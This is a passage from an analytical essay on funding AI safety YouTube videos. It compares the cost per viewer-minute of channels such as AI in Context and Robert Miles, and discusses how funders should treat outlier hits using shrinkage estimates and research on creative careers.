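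Podcasts' results may also be too favorable. Viewers watched only 12% of the length of Trazzi's most viewed podcasts, so assuming 33% could nearly triple a podcast's estimated viewing time. Trazzi also suspected that some podcasts had bought many of their views through advertising, because they had far fewer likes than usual. Abramovitch saw no problem with that as long as the advertising counted as a cost. Another commenter, Neel Nanda, replied that people who see an advertisement haven't chosen to watch and may have little interest, and Chen agreed.

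Robert Miles thought the ranking had underestimated the cost-effectiveness of his work by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. He had received about $300,000 in grants, while the ranking used a cost of $1 million. Viewers had spent 46 million minutes on his channel, compared with the ranking's estimate of 32 million, and another 75 to 97 million on his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up. The Computerphile videos also had production costs and an existing audience that Miles's grants didn't pay for. Correcting only the viewing time on Miles's own channel would raise its result from 32 to 46 viewer-minutes per dollar.

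Rational Animations ranked eighth even though it had the most views. This surprised Trazzi, who questioned its audience score of 4, compared with 12 for Miles. Abramovitch had based Miles's score on asking about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Trazzi thought this partly reflected how early Miles had started.

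Abramovitch's main defence was that Rational Animations had spent more than all the other channels combined and ranked eighth on viewing time per dollar even before any quality scores. That answers the complaint about the audience score. But the studio's next video wouldn't necessarily be poor value, because some of the $4.4 million probably went on building a team that it wouldn't have to build again.

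### What AI in Context paid for an hour of viewing

Messinger estimates that the first video cost about $160,000, which is higher than the ranking's estimate. Both include roughly the same direct costs. Most of the difference comes from how they value about 450 hours of staff time, which works out to about $244 an hour in Messinger's figures and $167 in the ranking.

The cost per hour at the forecast number of views takes three steps:

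1. The video had 1.4 million watch hours from 8.9 million views, or about 9.4 minutes per view.
2. At that rate, 15,000 views would have brought about 2,360 watch hours, and 50,000 views about 7,870.
3. Dividing $160,000 by those hours gives $68 and $20.

| | Views | Watch hours | Cost per hour | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First video, low forecast | 15,000 | 2,360 | $68 | 0.9 |
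| First video, high forecast | 50,000 | 7,870 | $20 | 3 |
| First video, actual | 8.9 million | 1.4 million | $0.11 | 525 |
| Second video, actual | 2.7 million | 419,000 | $0.42 | 144 |
| Both videos, actual | 11.6 million | 1.82 million | $0.18 | 327 |

Messinger gives a cost of $0.39 per hour for the second video, but dividing its total cost of $174,000 by its watch hours gives $0.42. The pooled cost per hour is still much closer to the first video's than to the second's, because the first video had 77% of the watch time.

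By the team's forecast, the first video would have been a poor way to buy attention. Even the high forecast comes to only 3 viewer-minutes per dollar, compared with 8 from promoting an existing YouTube video. If the forecast allows for rare hits, with σ = 2, a median of 27,400 views implies a mean of about 200,000. This lowers the expected cost to about $5 per viewer-hour, or 12 viewer-minutes per dollar, slightly better than advertising.

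One hit can also change the apparent efficiency of a whole organisation. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 calculated that it had spent $18 per hour of engagement with its work in 2024, when engagement totalled 579,000 hours. The first video alone had 2.4 times that many. If everything else had stayed as it was in 2024, adding the two videos would have cut the organisation's average cost per hour from $18 to under $5.

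### Removing the top video

Michael Dickens sorted ten channels by views per dollar in the comments on Abramovitch and Austin's ranking. The published data are sufficient to recalculate views per dollar for the first four without their most-viewed videos, leaving costs unchanged.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Without the biggest hits |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | about 160 |
| AI in Context | 36 | no videos left |
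| Species | 35 | about 17 |
| Future of Life Institute | 35 | about 10 |

Trazzi's clips stay in first place when the biggest videos are excluded, because the biggest clip had only about a quarter of their views. Species loses half its total without its *AI 2027* video, and the institute loses most of its total without its three films. AI in Context drops from second place to zero, since it had released only one long video at the time. If its second video replaces the first, it gets 16 views per dollar, about the same as Species without the *AI 2027* video.

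Cognitive Revolution was fifth with 23 views per dollar, and would move up to second with all its videos counted. It might not stay second without its own biggest hit, but nobody has published the figures to check. Removing a top video shows how much a channel's rank depends on one result, but it underestimates what the channel is worth, because funders are partly paying for the chance of a hit.

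The choice of unit can matter just as much. Dickens also combined views per dollar and viewer-minutes per dollar using their geometric mean (the square root of their product). AI in Context came first on that measure, and Trazzi's clips fell to fifth.

### Average cost and the next grant

All of these figures are averages, which divide a channel's total viewing by its total spending. A funder deciding on a grant needs the marginal figure, which is how much viewing the grant would add. Abramovitch and Austin acknowledged that they measured the average and that the marginal figure would probably be more useful.

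The average depends heavily on when views are counted. Going by Dickens's figure, AI in Context's first video had about 4.5 million views at the time of the ranking. 80,000 Hours reported 5.1 million in its review, and by late December the video had 8.9 million. Its views per dollar nearly doubled after the ranking with no further production spending.

The ranking came too early to count Species' "attempted murder" video. It used a figure of about 7 million views for the channel and assumed costs of $200,000. Spartz released the video less than three weeks later, and it reached 8 million views in three weeks, according to *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success*. That was more than the whole channel had drawn when the ranking was made.

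A snapshot taken just after a hit is more likely to mislead a funder, because that is when people tend to ask for money. A funder who had paid for AI in Context's second video expecting it to match the first would have got 144 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 525.

The third video was probably more expensive. It took longer to make, and Messinger and Floyd describe a larger team, with a full-time director and an extra editor. The permanent video staff had doubled to four, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), and a job listing by Koehler (2026) offered $125,000 to $145,000 a year for someone to support the channel's presenter. The team hasn't published the video's cost, but if it was $250,000 and the video got a million views with the same watch time per view, each dollar bought 38 viewer-minutes. That would be nearly five times what advertising buys, but a fourteenth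 of the first video's result.

Extra money may not lead to another video. Messinger calls scriptwriting the team's biggest bottleneck, so a grant for better cameras would probably have added very few viewer-minutes in 2025, while a good writer might have added many.

Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* begins its case for paying twenty new creators with an average of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar across existing AI safety videos. Fundraisers can easily treat such an average as a guarantee of future results, but new creators have no established audience, and the average leaves out people who tried and gave up.

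The Frame Fellowship's first cohort is a partial test of that figure. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* gives an estimated 7 million views but no cost. If the average view lasted 30 seconds, the fellows produced 3.5 million viewer-minutes, and Frame would have matched 120 viewer-minutes per dollar only if it cost less than $30,000. That is implausibly little for housing and supporting 11 people in San Francisco for eight weeks. If the average view lasted three minutes, Frame could have cost up to $175,000 and still matched the figure.

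This test doesn't count anything the fellows achieve later. The host of Doom Debates, a show near the bottom of the ranking, similarly objected to judging young channels by their early results. Abramovitch had left out future growth because creators would all argue that their own channels were about to grow. That makes sense for a public ranking, but it works badly for a fellowship, where later growth is the whole purpose.

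### Whether watching changes anything

Viewing time is valuable to a funder only if it leads to something else. One commenter on the ranking compared QAVM to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the cases of malaria it prevents. Abramovitch agreed that the real aims were things like career changes, protests and letters to governments, and used viewing time as a stand-in for engagement.

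It isn't clear how well viewer-minutes measure a video's value. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the longer video would have more viewer-minutes. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but would prefer the hour-long video if it had 5 or 6 million viewers. Even with Abramovitch's preference, a minute of the short video could be worth up to 1.8 times a minute of the long one. QAVM has no term for length, so it favours long videos unless the person scoring them compensates in the other terms.

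Messinger compares an hour of video with an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Video viewers are less likely to be the people the organisation wants to reach and probably engage less deeply, but more of them would never have found it otherwise. Messinger considers anything from a third to a three-hundredth of a reading hour reasonable. Dividing the cost per hour by those values gives the cost of the equivalent of one reading hour:

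| | If a video hour is worth 1/3 | If it is worth 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| First video, actual | $0.34 | $34 |
| Second video, actual | $1.25 | $125 |
| Both videos, actual | $0.55 | $55 |
| First video, at the forecast | $61 to $203 | $6,100 to $20,300 |

Messinger writes that even at 1/300, the cost is towards the lower end for programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. That is reassuring for the first video, but the second would cost nearly four times as much per reading hour. At the forecast number of views, the pessimistic value would have made the project very hard to justify.

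In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi proposes measuring actions instead of viewing time. The formula keeps the three quality scores but replaces viewing time with the number of views multiplied by the share that lead to a requested action. The Siliconversations video does very well on this measure because at least 2.5% of its views led to an email to a representative. Rational Animations' video for ControlAI needed a rate of only 0.14% to produce as many emails, but by Trazzi's account it fell well short of that rate.

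Counting actions favours videos that ask for something quick, even though an email that takes 17 seconds to send may have little effect on a politician. Trazzi admits the measure could be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step towards a career change that takes years. But the data should be fairly easy to get. Trazzi suggests that organisations such as 80,000 Hours and ControlAI publish how much traffic their websites get from each video.

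There is some evidence that media coverage can change beliefs about AI risk, though little of it concerns YouTube. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about threats to humanity, surveys people who have seen its media work. Its founder reported in the comments on the ranking that, on average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and that the change persisted. Most of that work appeared in newspapers and magazines, but the group also tested some YouTube videos.

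The founder estimated that the group had changed the minds of 1.8 million people in total. At 22%, that requires about 8 million readers or viewers. The founder said the audience estimates relied mostly on circulation figures and might be too high. Many people who buy a magazine skip any given article. A funder also can't apply the 22% directly to AI in Context's 8.9 million views, because the average view lasted less than a third of the video.

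Another commenter, Martin Percy, runs interactive video workshops that ask people at the start and end how important AI is. The share of people who compared its importance to that of the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to about 40%. But Percy made the workshops, reported no comparison group, and asked the second question before people left. Someone who stops watching a YouTube video after nine minutes may react quite differently.

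In January 2026, AI in Context still lacked its own measure of impact. Messinger told a reader that the team didn't know how much impact it was having and called this its "biggest open question". For the third video, the team made the suggested next steps clearer and built a web page to help viewers choose one. Visits to that page would at least show how many people did something after watching.

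Surveys of the whole public can't show what effect the videos had. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, had found that people rank existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The most popular videos had drawn tens of millions of views by then, but the low ranking doesn't prove they failed, because nobody knows how people would have ranked the risk without them.

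A Berkeley student proposed a more direct test on Manifund. Eight groups of ten people would watch AI safety videos while the organiser recorded what they understood and whether they wanted to learn more. Three raters would also score transcripts and comments for about 50 videos, to see whether YouTube's statistics correlate with understanding. With 80 viewers, an estimate that 22% changed their minds would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and people who come to a screening in Berkeley are not typical viewers. The plan would be more convincing if some groups watched something unrelated for comparison. It would cost $14,800, less than a tenth of what AI in Context spent on either of its first two videos.

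## How funders should treat an outlier hit

An outlier hit is a video that gets many times the views its creator or similar creators usually get. A funder would have to decide how much credit to give a programme for such a hit even if it knew exactly what a minute of viewing was worth. Counting the video in full, discounting it or leaving it out can lead to quite different decisions about the next grant.

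### The argument for counting hits in full

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, explained why it would fund work with more than a 90% chance of failure. It called this approach "hits-based giving". Applied to videos, the argument has four premises:

1. A funder should try to do as much good as possible in total, however many of its projects fail.
2. A few successes do most of the good.
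3. The good that a video does rises roughly in proportion to its views.
4. Nobody can reliably pick the hits in advance, so the failures are part of the cost of getting them.

If all four are true, a funder should divide a programme's total results by its total costs, with the hits included.

Open Philanthropy illustrates the first premise with two $1 million grants that it would consider equally good. One would certainly prevent 500 early deaths, and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. In practice, nobody knows the probability of success. In *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the argument, Coefficient Giving is a little more cautious. It suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants in some cases.

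Open Philanthropy supports the second premise with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which may have saved over a billion people from starvation, and Katharine McCormick paid for early research on the contraceptive pill. One such success could make up for many failures. But a list of famous successes doesn't show how many failures there were. Open Philanthropy admits this in a footnote, and replies that its examples come from a fairly small group of prominent philanthropists. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count the hits and offered $1,500 to anyone who carried it out.

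The evidence is much better for videos, at least if success means views. In every large YouTube sample, a small share of videos gets a large share of the views.

Funders can partly predict which videos will do well. They can't tell which SciShow episode will do best, but they can be fairly sure that most episodes will get more views than a newcomer's first upload. Some failures are therefore avoidable, and funders shouldn't accept that all of them were necessary to get a hit.

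Open Philanthropy also compares philanthropy with venture capital, in which investors back many young companies and expect a few enormous successes to pay for the rest. The comparison is weaker for videos. An investor in a successful company profits as it grows, whereas a funder who backed a successful video has to pay again for the next one, which may flop. An investor also can't lose more than the original investment, but a misleading video with ten million views could do harm far out of proportion to its budget.

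### Whether value rises with views

The hardest premise to defend is that value is proportional to views. If it is true, a video with ten million views is worth 1,000 videos with 10,000 each. That might be roughly right for a funder who only wants more people to have heard of AI risk. It is less plausible for an organisation looking for job applicants, since the few thousand people who might apply could be among the first to watch. The Siliconversations video for ControlAI led to more emails to politicians than the far more popular one by Rational Animations.

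A video's value could also rise faster than its views. Politicians can ignore a video that 50,000 people have seen, but may feel they have to respond to one that all their constituents are discussing. A campaign that needs politicians to respond might get almost nothing from a hundred modestly successful videos.

How much a hit counts depends heavily on this choice. Suppose value rises with the square root of views, so that a video needs 100 times the views to do ten times as much good. The ten-million-view video is then worth about 32 of the small ones instead of 1,000. In the August 2025 listing of Species videos, the biggest video had 52% of the views but would have 27% of the value. If views follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, the top 1% of videos get 37% of the views but provide 9% of the value.

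Funders rarely say which of these they believe. They could do so by stating, before they see any results, how many videos with 100,000 views they would give up for one with ten million.

### The argument for discounting hits

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. Views vary widely among one creator's videos, mostly for reasons that the creator can't repeat at will.
2. People look closely at a programme because it had a hit, so the records they see are better than typical ones.
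3. A funder should give credit only for results that are likely to happen again.

The conclusion is that evaluators should discount the hit heavily, or remove it and judge the programme on the rest.

Research on creative careers supports the first premise. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) covers more than four million people in film, music, publishing and science. The researchers measured a work's success by how many people had rated, played or cited it, and separated the variation into a part that stays with each person and a part that changes from work to work. On a log scale, the part that changes accounted for 51% of the variation in classical music and hip-hop, rising to about 56% in astronomy.

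Janosov and colleagues use "luck" to mean any part of a work's success that varies between one person's works. If a creator finds a perfect topic once and never finds another as good, the difference counts as luck under this definition. The success may still be deserved, even if the creator can't repeat it.

The second premise is clearly true of AI risk videos, as the attention paid to AI in Context shows. The third is reasonable when choosing what to fund next, but it makes little sense when assessing what a past grant achieved, because views gained through luck are still part of the grant's reach.

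### What happened and what will happen next

The two arguments apply to different questions. To measure what past spending achieved, the funder should count every view, including all 8.9 million for AI in Context's first video. The funder shouldn't subtract views because of luck, but it would be more reasonable to subtract some if those viewers would otherwise have watched another channel's video about *AI 2027*, since the grant added little for them. The funder must also count the cost of every failure, or the hit will look cheaper than it was.

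Total views are a poor guide to what the next grant will achieve, because the next video is unlikely to be as lucky as the hit. But leaving the hit out is also a mistake. A video that gets 300 times the usual number of views is some evidence that its creator is unusually good, and leaving it out ignores that evidence and treats future hits as impossible.

A funder can therefore call the first video an extraordinary success and still expect much less from the second. The practical problem is estimating how much less to expect.

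### Shrinking a hit towards the average

The standard solution is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate based on few results towards the average of its reference class, the group of comparable creators. Views vary by multiples, so the calculation uses their natural logarithms. It needs three numbers:

- m, the log of the median views for the reference class
- τ, the standard deviation between creators, which measures how much their typical views differ
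- σ, the standard deviation between one creator's videos

The funder has two sources of information about a creator's typical log views. The reference class suggests m, with a variance of τ². The creator's own record suggests ȳ, the average log views of n videos, with a variance of σ²/n. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate weights each source by 1 divided by its variance:

estimate = (m/τ² + ȳ × n/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

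This simplifies to

estimate = m + w(ȳ − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

The weight w is the share of the gap between the creator and the reference class that the funder should expect to last. It is higher when there are more videos and when creators differ more from one another, and lower when a single creator's results vary widely from video to video.

Take a reference median of 30,000 views, near the middle of the range that AI in Context's team forecast for its first video. Let τ be 1 and σ be 1.5, which are assumptions rather than measurements. About two thirds of creators then have typical views between 11,000 and 82,000, and about two thirds of a creator's videos get within a factor of 4.5 of that creator's usual number. After one video with 8.9 million views:

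1. The weight is 1 / (1 + 2.25), or 0.31.
2. The video got 297 times the reference median, and the natural log of 297 is 5.69.
3. Multiplying 5.69 by the weight gives 1.75.
4. Undoing the logarithm gives e^1.75, or about 5.8, so the predicted median for the next video is about 170,000 views.

That is 2% of what the first video got, but nearly six times what the funder would have predicted without that result. The 90% range runs from about 10,000 to 2.9 million.

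The expected number of views, which includes the chance of another hit, is about 750,000. That works out to about 41 viewer-minutes per dollar, five times as many as advertising, using the second video's actual cost of $174,000 and the first video's watch time per view. The predicted median number of views gives about 9 viewer-minutes per dollar, slightly more than advertising. A funder who discounted the hit this heavily could still have sensibly paid for the second video.

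The formula already allows for extreme results usually being partly lucky, so funders don't need to apply an extra discount when they pick a creator because of a hit. The adjustment is correct only if the reference class includes creators who failed, because a median taken from well-known channels would be far too high for an unknown channel.

### What the second video changes

AI in Context's second video got 2.7 million views, about 16 times the predicted median. Under the assumptions, it had about a 5% chance of doing that well. With two videos, the weight rises to 0.47 and the predicted median for the third is about 330,000 views.

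The prediction has nearly doubled even though the second video got less than a third of the views of the first. One enormous result could easily be luck, but two very large ones are more likely to come from a creator well above the reference class. Under these assumptions, only about one new creator in 4,200 would match the average log views of these first two videos.

A result that unlikely suggests that the assumptions are wrong. The table shows what happens when one of them changes at a time.

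| Assumptions | Predicted median after one video | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Reference median 30,000, τ = 1, σ = 1.5 | 170,000 | 330,000 |
| Creators differ more (τ = 2) | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |
| One creator's videos differ less (σ = 0.85) | 820,000 | 1.3 million |
| Higher reference median (300,000) | 850,000 | 1.1 million |

The higher reference median is perhaps the easiest to justify. AI in Context, with its film crew and large newsletter, may never have been comparable to typical new channels. The value of 0.85 comes from seven of Species' more successful videos, and would be higher if the channel's early flops were included.

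The third video passed a million views within about two months, which fits any of the three alternatives better than the original assumptions. But someone who knows the results can always find assumptions that fit them. A fair test would be to choose one row now and compare it with the fourth video.

### How stable a creator's ability is

The formula treats a creator's typical views as fixed. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, using 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by how many citations it had after ten years, and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Citations to the physicist's other papers did not rise in the lead-up to it or stay higher afterwards.

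In one model of scientific careers, a paper's impact is Q × p, where Q is fixed for each scientist and p is drawn at random for each paper. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q changed no more between the first and second halves of their careers than chance would produce.

Because Q depends on the average log of a scientist's citations, one hit barely changes it. The same is true of videos. If a creator has 19 videos with 10,000 views and one with three million, the hit multiplies the ordinary average by 16 but raises the geometric mean by only a third. Janosov and colleagues give the example of Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*. By their measure he has a Q of only 4.8, compared with 1,719 for Christopher Nolan, who has had many big films.

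These studies also provide a check on the assumed values of τ and σ. After one video, the weight is simply the share of variation that stays with the creator:

| Source of the estimate | Share that changes from work to work | Weight after one video | Predicted median for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinatra and colleagues, physicists | 82% | 0.18 | 86,000 |
| The assumptions above | 69% | 0.31 | 170,000 |
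| Janosov and colleagues, lowest and highest shares above | 51% to 56% | 0.44 to 0.49 | 380,000 to 500,000 |

The physicists had all lasted decades in one profession, so they probably differed less in ability than a broader group would. The track records of established creators may likewise differ mostly by chance, but a funder choosing among all applicants will see larger differences in ability.

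Not everyone accepts that Q measures ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that an upgraded model of random citation could produce the same pattern without any differences in talent. In the model, scientists cite a few random papers and copy some of their references. A video creator's good record may likewise come from an audience won by early luck, so a funder shouldn't assume that the creator would do equally well on a new channel.

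Other research suggests that ability comes and goes. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists. An artist's two most expensive works were 1.48 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance, and the figures for directors and scientists were similar. Between 82% and 91% of people had at least one hot streak, a period when their work was better than usual, and most of those had only one. Streaks typically lasted about four to six years and could start at any point in a career, which explains why the timing of a person's best work looks random.

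A hit is some evidence that a creator is in a good period, so a funder has a reason to act before it ends. But the effect is modest. In a career of 50 works, the chance that the best two are consecutive would rise from 4%, if the order were random, to about 6%. Liu and colleagues measured directors' success by viewers' ratings, which may be steadier than audience size.

### What a hit does to the next video's audience

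A first hit also gives the next video a larger starting audience. The shrinkage formula treats AI in Context's first two results as independent, but some of the second video's success may be due to the first, which had brought the channel more than 150,000 subscribers.

Even if all 150,000 subscribers had watched the second video once, they would account for less than 6% of its views. YouTube could also have recommended it to people who had watched the first video without subscribing, but nobody outside the channel can tell how many such viewers there were. *Engagement dynamics and sensitivity analysis of YouTube videos* (2016) lists subscriber count among the five main predictors of a video's popularity, along with first-day views. It also reports that early videos in a series following one video game usually get more views than later ones, so a string of sequels could lose views in the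 same way.

The audience from a hit can disappear quickly. *Hot Streaks on Social Media* (Garimella and West, 2019) examined the complete histories of Twitter users and found that their most successful posts clustered together. Among verified users, 86% had at least one hot streak of more than ten posts, compared with less than 30% when the researchers shuffled the order of posts. New followers who shared many posts drove these streaks, but most of those followers soon lost interest.

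News outlets seem to gain little from going viral. *Evaluating the effect of viral news on social media engagement* (Sangiorgio, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) compared likes and comments on European outlets' posts before and after their most successful ones. Of the 3,624 viral videos it identified on 161 YouTube channels, only 1,100 had a detectable effect over the next two weeks. Decreases were slightly more common than increases. Effects that appeared quickly also faded faster.

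A viral post usually preceded a decline if the channel had been growing, and a recovery if it had been in a slump. Some of this probably comes from the method, which projects the earlier trend forwards, so a channel that merely stops growing counts as having declined. News outlets also publish constantly and already have audiences, so a hit can add less for them than for a channel with a single video.

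A funder could raise the reference median after a hit to allow for the larger audience, then lower it if the new viewers don't come back. The funder could tell within a few months from the channel's figures for returning viewers.

### How many attempts a programme needs

Whether a programme has a hit depends heavily on how many videos it makes. If each video has a 2% chance of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit among n videos is 1 − 0.98^n.

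| Number of videos | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 114 | 90% |

The 2% figure is an illustration, but it isn't unreasonable, because under the earlier assumptions a new creator's video has a 2.6% chance of reaching a million views.

If 100 equally good programmes each made 50 videos, and each video had a 2% chance of being a hit, about 36 programmes would have no hit, 37 would have one and 26 would have at least two. An evaluator who ranked them by hits would find impressive explanations for the top programmes' success, even though only luck separated them from the rest. If each programme made only ten videos, about 82 would have no hit, so a funder who cancels a programme for having no hit in ten attempts is acting on very little evidence about its quality.

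Studios need years to make ten attempts. AI in Context released three long videos in eight months, and at that pace ten would take about three years. In March 2026, Messinger and Floyd described a plan for three people to work on scripts in parallel, which could shorten that time if writing is the bottleneck.

Spreading the first attempts across creators also protects a funder against betting on someone who will never have a hit. Suppose half of all creators have a 4% chance of a hit with each video and the other half have no chance. Fifty videos from 50 randomly chosen creators still have a 64% chance of including a hit. If one randomly chosen creator makes all 50, the chance falls to 44%, because the funder may have picked someone from the second half.

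### Rules for the next grant

Funders can ask for a forecast of each video's reach before its release, with a median and a 90% range. Coefficient Giving already has its staff forecast the odds that grants will succeed and track the results. As Martin and colleagues point out, isolated predictions can't show how accurate a forecaster is, especially if someone selects them after the results come in. If the ranges are well calibrated, about two of every 20 results should fall outside them. Five or more would suggest that the ranges are too narrow, since that would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

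These forecasts affect who gets funded, so applicants have a reason to predict too many views, and creators whose renewal depends on beating the forecast have a reason to predict too few. A second forecast from someone with no stake in the grant would help.

Programmes should also report the number of videos and the median views per video alongside the total. Five million views could come from 50 videos with 100,000 each or from one hit and 49 failures, and only the median would show which. The median is more useful for forecasting than as a target, because a funder who rewards high medians will discourage experiments. A creator can protect a median by repeating a safe format and never trying the strange idea that might reach ten million people.

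Staged grants start small and grow if early results are good. Coefficient Giving did this with the movement to build more housing, increasing its support after early activists proved more effective than expected. The risk is judging too soon. Suppose one creator's typical views are 2.7 times another's, which is one standard deviation under the assumptions above. After one video each, the better creator will be behind about 32% of the time. This falls to 15% after five videos each and 7% after ten.

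Small stages also make it hard to hire people. Coefficient Giving sometimes makes multi-year grants so that organisations can expand with confidence. A sensible compromise is to guarantee a studio enough money for several videos, then review them together. After a hit, the funder should ask whether the creator still needs the money. Abramovitch and Austin expect the best channels to pay for themselves eventually, and other donors are likely to notice a hit too.

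The choice between many small grants and a few large ones depends on how fast the chance of a hit rises with the budget. One AI in Context video costs about as much as 34 videos at $5,000 each. If each cheap video has a 2% chance of a hit, the batch has about a 50% chance of producing at least one. The expensive video would need roughly the same chance to match that, and it might have it, since all three of AI in Context's videos have passed a million views.

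The 2% figure could easily be too high for cheap videos. The Frame Fellowship's first 260 pieces got about seven million views in total, so at most seven (2.7%) can have reached a million, and probably far fewer did. Small grants also take staff time to review. Open Philanthropy's advice to support strong leaders with few conditions favours larger grants. But a funder has to find those leaders first, and small grants are one way to do that.

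Funders who want steadier reach can pay established channels. If a channel's videos have a median of 500,000 views and a σ of 1, the 90% range for its next video is about 97,000 to 2.6 million views, and the expected value is about 820,000. Under the earlier assumptions, a new creator's video has an expected 150,000 views, so a funder who cares only about immediate reach should be willing to pay up to 5.4 times as much for a video from the established channel.

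That comparison leaves out what the funder gets afterwards. Funding a new creator's video may reveal someone who can make many more, while a sponsored video usually leaves the sponsor without a channel or subscribers. An established channel's viewers may also distrust a paid message. A large funder can do both, using sponsorship for campaigns with a deadline and small grants to look for new talent.

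### Hits that spread a mistake

All of these rules assume that more views are better, but if a video misleads people, more views do more harm. Suppose a programme releases nine accurate videos with 100,000 views each and one misleading video with five million. If each misleading view does a fifth as much harm as an accurate view does good, the programme has done slightly more harm than good. Quality-adjusted viewing time can be negative for this reason, but a programme that reports only total views will count the misleading video as its biggest success.

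Hits may also be less accurate than ordinary videos. Sangiorgio and colleagues cite research finding that negative and extreme content tends to spread further and that false claims about COVID-19 were more likely to go viral than true ones. A creator who tests several titles and keeps the most popular could drift towards exaggeration without meaning to mislead anyone.

Backlash can grow faster than views. Few people will bother to criticise a mistake in a video with 20,000 views, but journalists and political opponents have a good reason to look for mistakes in one with ten million. They may then use any they find to dismiss more careful work on AI risk. Coefficient Giving warns that a badly run advocacy campaign can set back a policy goal, and recommends considering the worst plausible outcome of a grant as well as the best.

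Because nobody knows which video will become a hit, funders should pay for fact-checking on all of them. If a thorough check costs $2,000, it adds about 1% to the budget of a $170,000 documentary but 40% to that of a $5,000 video. For cheap videos, a funder could check the main claims before release and do a full review if views rise quickly. The review should include any title or thumbnail the creator changes after release.
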